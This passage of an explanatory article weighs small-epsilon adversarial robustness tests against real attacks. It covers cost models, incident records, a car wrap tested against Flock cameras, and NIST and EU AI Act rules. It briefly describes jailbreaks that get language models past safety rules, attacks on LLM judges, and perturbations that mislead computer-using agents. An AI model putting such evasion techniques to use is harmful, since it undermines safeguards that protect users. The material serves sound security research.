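Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can submit unaltered images until a model gets one wrong, and that robust models are more exposed to this because they are less accurate on clean images. By Bunzel's figures for CIFAR-10, the top robust model misclassifies 6.4% of clean images and the best ordinary model about 0.5%, so this attacker would find roughly 13 times as many mistakes in the robust model.

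Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with this reasoning in a separate passage. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. Small perturbations have often met all three conditions on undefended models.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, weigh the two kinds of error by their cost. Their model assumes that a robust classifier stops attacks almost completely. With an allowance for attacks that still succeed, and leaving out the extra cost of training, the robust model is worth using when

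r × p × g > (1 − p) × z

Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and r is the harm from a successful attack divided by the harm from an ordinary mistake. The variable g is the share of attacks that only the robust model stops, and z is the accuracy that model loses on clean inputs.

For the best CIFAR-10 models, z is 0.059. If attacks at 8/255 always fool the ordinary model, g is about 0.75. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the robust model reduces total harm only when more than 7% of all inputs are attacks. If it does 100 times as much harm, about one attack in 1,300 inputs is enough.

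This calculation assumes that attackers stay within 8/255. If they use stickers or crops instead, g may be close to zero, and then almost no realistic attack rate would justify the lost accuracy.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies do not need robust models yet. They suggest cheaper measures, such as making users register, checking a random sample of predictions by hand, and retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also consider robust models necessary for antivirus software, because anyone can buy the product and study the detector at home.

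### Why researchers still use the bound

The main defence of small-epsilon tests is that they set a minimum standard. An attacker who can make large changes to an image can also make small ones that preserve its meaning. A model that fails against these small changes is therefore not robust to the wider range of attacks, but it may pass and still fail against larger ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness within epsilon necessary but not sufficient. Even as a minimum standard, the test is only valid if epsilon is sensible, since some CIFAR-10 images no longer clearly show their labelled class after an attack at 8/255.

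Gilmer and colleagues showed that a model can withstand attacks within a set perturbation limit and still fail on other simple changes. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier that other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within an L-infinity limit of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels and left the digits readable, its accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a line across each digit at a random angle. They used no knowledge of the model's parameters, and half the time they caused an error within six tries.

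The bound also makes measurement easier. Researchers can assume that a small enough change leaves the correct label the same, so a computer can score thousands of attacks without a person checking the labels. Borji would instead count any change that leaves the correct label the same, including rotation, blur and visible marks. This definition is closer to what a deployed system has to handle, but someone would have to check which altered images keep their label.

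Failures inside the epsilon ball are also evidence about how a model recognises things. Borji argues that people rely heavily on shape and edges, while many image networks rely more on texture. He cites 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues on patterns that predict labels well in ordinary data but stop doing so after tiny changes to the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise treats the gap between people and machines as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy.

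This is a good scientific reason to study small perturbations, but it is not evidence that anyone will use them to cause harm. People's judgments may sometimes depend on these patterns too, since Veerabadran and colleagues found that small perturbations slightly sway human choices.

A small epsilon is easiest to justify in practice for uploads that people review, because someone may want a picture to look ordinary to viewers while misleading an AI-image detector or a computer-using agent. Most research on such agents came after Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 search.

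People who see an altered image usually have no original to compare it with. The attacker can pick a photograph with enough texture to hide the noise, or make a larger change that looks like a photo filter. A test in which people see single images, some clean and some altered, fits this situation better than a fixed epsilon.

The altered ballots come closest to the first row of the table, because the voter has to see an empty bubble. But after printing, the same perturbation size gave very different results on different models, so epsilon alone did not predict whether votes would change.

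### Are the problems becoming harder to measure?

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial research made slow progress on small perturbations and has since moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model past its safety rules. With an image classifier, researchers can fix epsilon and count wrong labels, but a jailbreak can be any text, and someone has to decide whether the model's answer is harmful.

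Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, but that model can make mistakes and can itself be attacked. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a later team may not be able to repeat a test. The search for attacks has also become less reliable, because gradients work well on pixels, which can change by tiny amounts, but less well on text, where one word has to replace another. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better jailbreaks than automated methods do.

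The attacks on vision-language models have some of the same problems despite their fixed epsilon, because their success rates depend heavily on how closely an answer has to match the target.

Rando and colleagues also give the opposing view, that the work looks messier because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. They suggest that researchers state whether each paper is meant to show a real danger or to improve scientific understanding, but they do not ask everyone to return to Lp balls. A paper on a real danger can be valuable even when the harm is hard to measure exactly, while a scientific study needs a narrow, well-defined problem. A small-epsilon benchmark is much better suited to scientific study than to showing a real danger.

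### How real attackers work

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial inputs. The evasive phishing pages with cropped, masked and blurred images come from this work. Most of the other pages that confused the detector were unlike anything in its training data.

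The paper also describes Facebook's spam defences, which combine machine learning with other methods in several layers. The first layers block large-scale attempts, including attacks that send many queries. Deep learning works best in the last layer, which few messages reach. A spammer has to get past every layer, so fooling one model may achieve nothing.

Counting queries is a poor way to estimate an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on knowledge of phishing rather than an attack algorithm. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

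Published success rates may also overstate what an outsider can do. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks worked less well on commercial cloud services than research papers suggest, partly because of common mistakes in how researchers test attacks.

Attackers can search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best result and repeats. The lack of gradients in real attacks is therefore only weak evidence that attackers never optimise their inputs.

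### The record of malicious use

The attacks on cars, drones and computer-using agents described so far were all demonstrations by researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for malicious ones in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no real incident caused by adversarial examples or by an attack that used gradients.

Raff and colleagues took most of their cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the US non-profit MITRE, and added some well-known research papers. They left out ATLAS cases with no independent details and those that relied on human effort alone. Eight remained:

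| Case | What happened | Type of event |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Text associated with safe files made malware look harmless | Weakness that outsiders reported |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders built a copy of the filter and used it to design emails that passed | Weakness that outsiders reported |
| Patterned paper on a hat | Face recognition failed to identify the wearer | Academic test |
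| Voice identification | An added sound made a system accept the wrong speaker | Academic test |
| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by sending it sentences | Academic test |
| Face-recognition service | A configuration error exposed code and training data | Security lapse |
| Bing search results | Google accused Microsoft of copying, which Microsoft denied | Commercial dispute |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed face checks and submitted false invoices | Crime |

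The tax fraud, which brought in $77 million, is the only clear crime on the list. The fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes, so they did not need to stay close to an original picture. None of the eight cases was an image attack within a small epsilon, and none caused physical injury.

The database search and the ATLAS review therefore contain no malicious, epsilon-bounded attack that caused physical harm, and more recent work has not added one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients in a real attempt to evade intrusion detection, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, not a new search.

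The database search dates from 2022, before AI agents that read screens were common. Successful attacks may also go unrecorded. To identify an attack after a crash, investigators would need the original camera frames and a reason to suspect tampering. A victim of a subtle attack on an online service might only see an odd answer. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

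### A car wrap made to confuse Flock cameras

An attack that was not limited to a small epsilon received wide press coverage in August 2026. Flock Safety's roadside cameras read licence plates and record details such as a car's make and colour. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a bright, chaotic pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. They presented the test at the Def Con security conference, and Swearingen said it had proved the pattern effective.

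Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* noted at the time that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. The result was more limited than the first headlines suggested. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only the body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

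Covering the windows also hides a normal feature of a car, so the pattern may not account for the whole effect. A fair comparison would use a car with plain vinyl over the same areas. Neither Carscoops article mentions such a comparison or gives a success rate over repeated passes at different speeds, distances and times of day.

Several other claims come only from Swearingen. He says the camera does not save a photograph when its confidence is below 75%. If so, the wrap works by lowering the confidence score without changing the 75% setting. He also says he ran about 31 million tests and found patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Fast Company Middle East (2026) describes these tests as digital, so they don't show how the patterns work on a moving car. Swearingen also has a commercial interest, because his project sells patterned clothing and had raised more than $130,000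 on Kickstarter by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*.

Even if the wrap works reliably, people would notice it immediately. That may not matter to someone who only wants to stay out of a searchable database, but it would help a witness or a police officer remember the car. There are simpler options. Schappert (2026) reports in *Fighting Flock* that people are also trying physical barriers, and Carscoops describes a clear plate sticker meant to confuse the software while leaving the number readable to people.

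### What NIST and the EU ask of developers

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary guidance and does not set an epsilon that a product has to withstand. It gives developers common terms for an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and reviews defences such as adversarial training and randomised smoothing. It also warns that these defences involve trade-offs, such as the one between robustness and accuracy, which each organisation has to weigh for its own use.

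Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but it does not set a limit on epsilon. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. The text does not limit these inputs to small or invisible changes, so it covers stickers as well as faint noise. A good robustness score at an epsilon of 8/255 could be part of a developer's evidence that a system meets the requirement, but would not be enough on its own.

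Article 15 does not apply directly to most AI in cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate approval rules, and lawmakers are to take the Act's requirements into account when they update those rules.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment and some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The dates that apply to developers depend on the outcome of that proposal.
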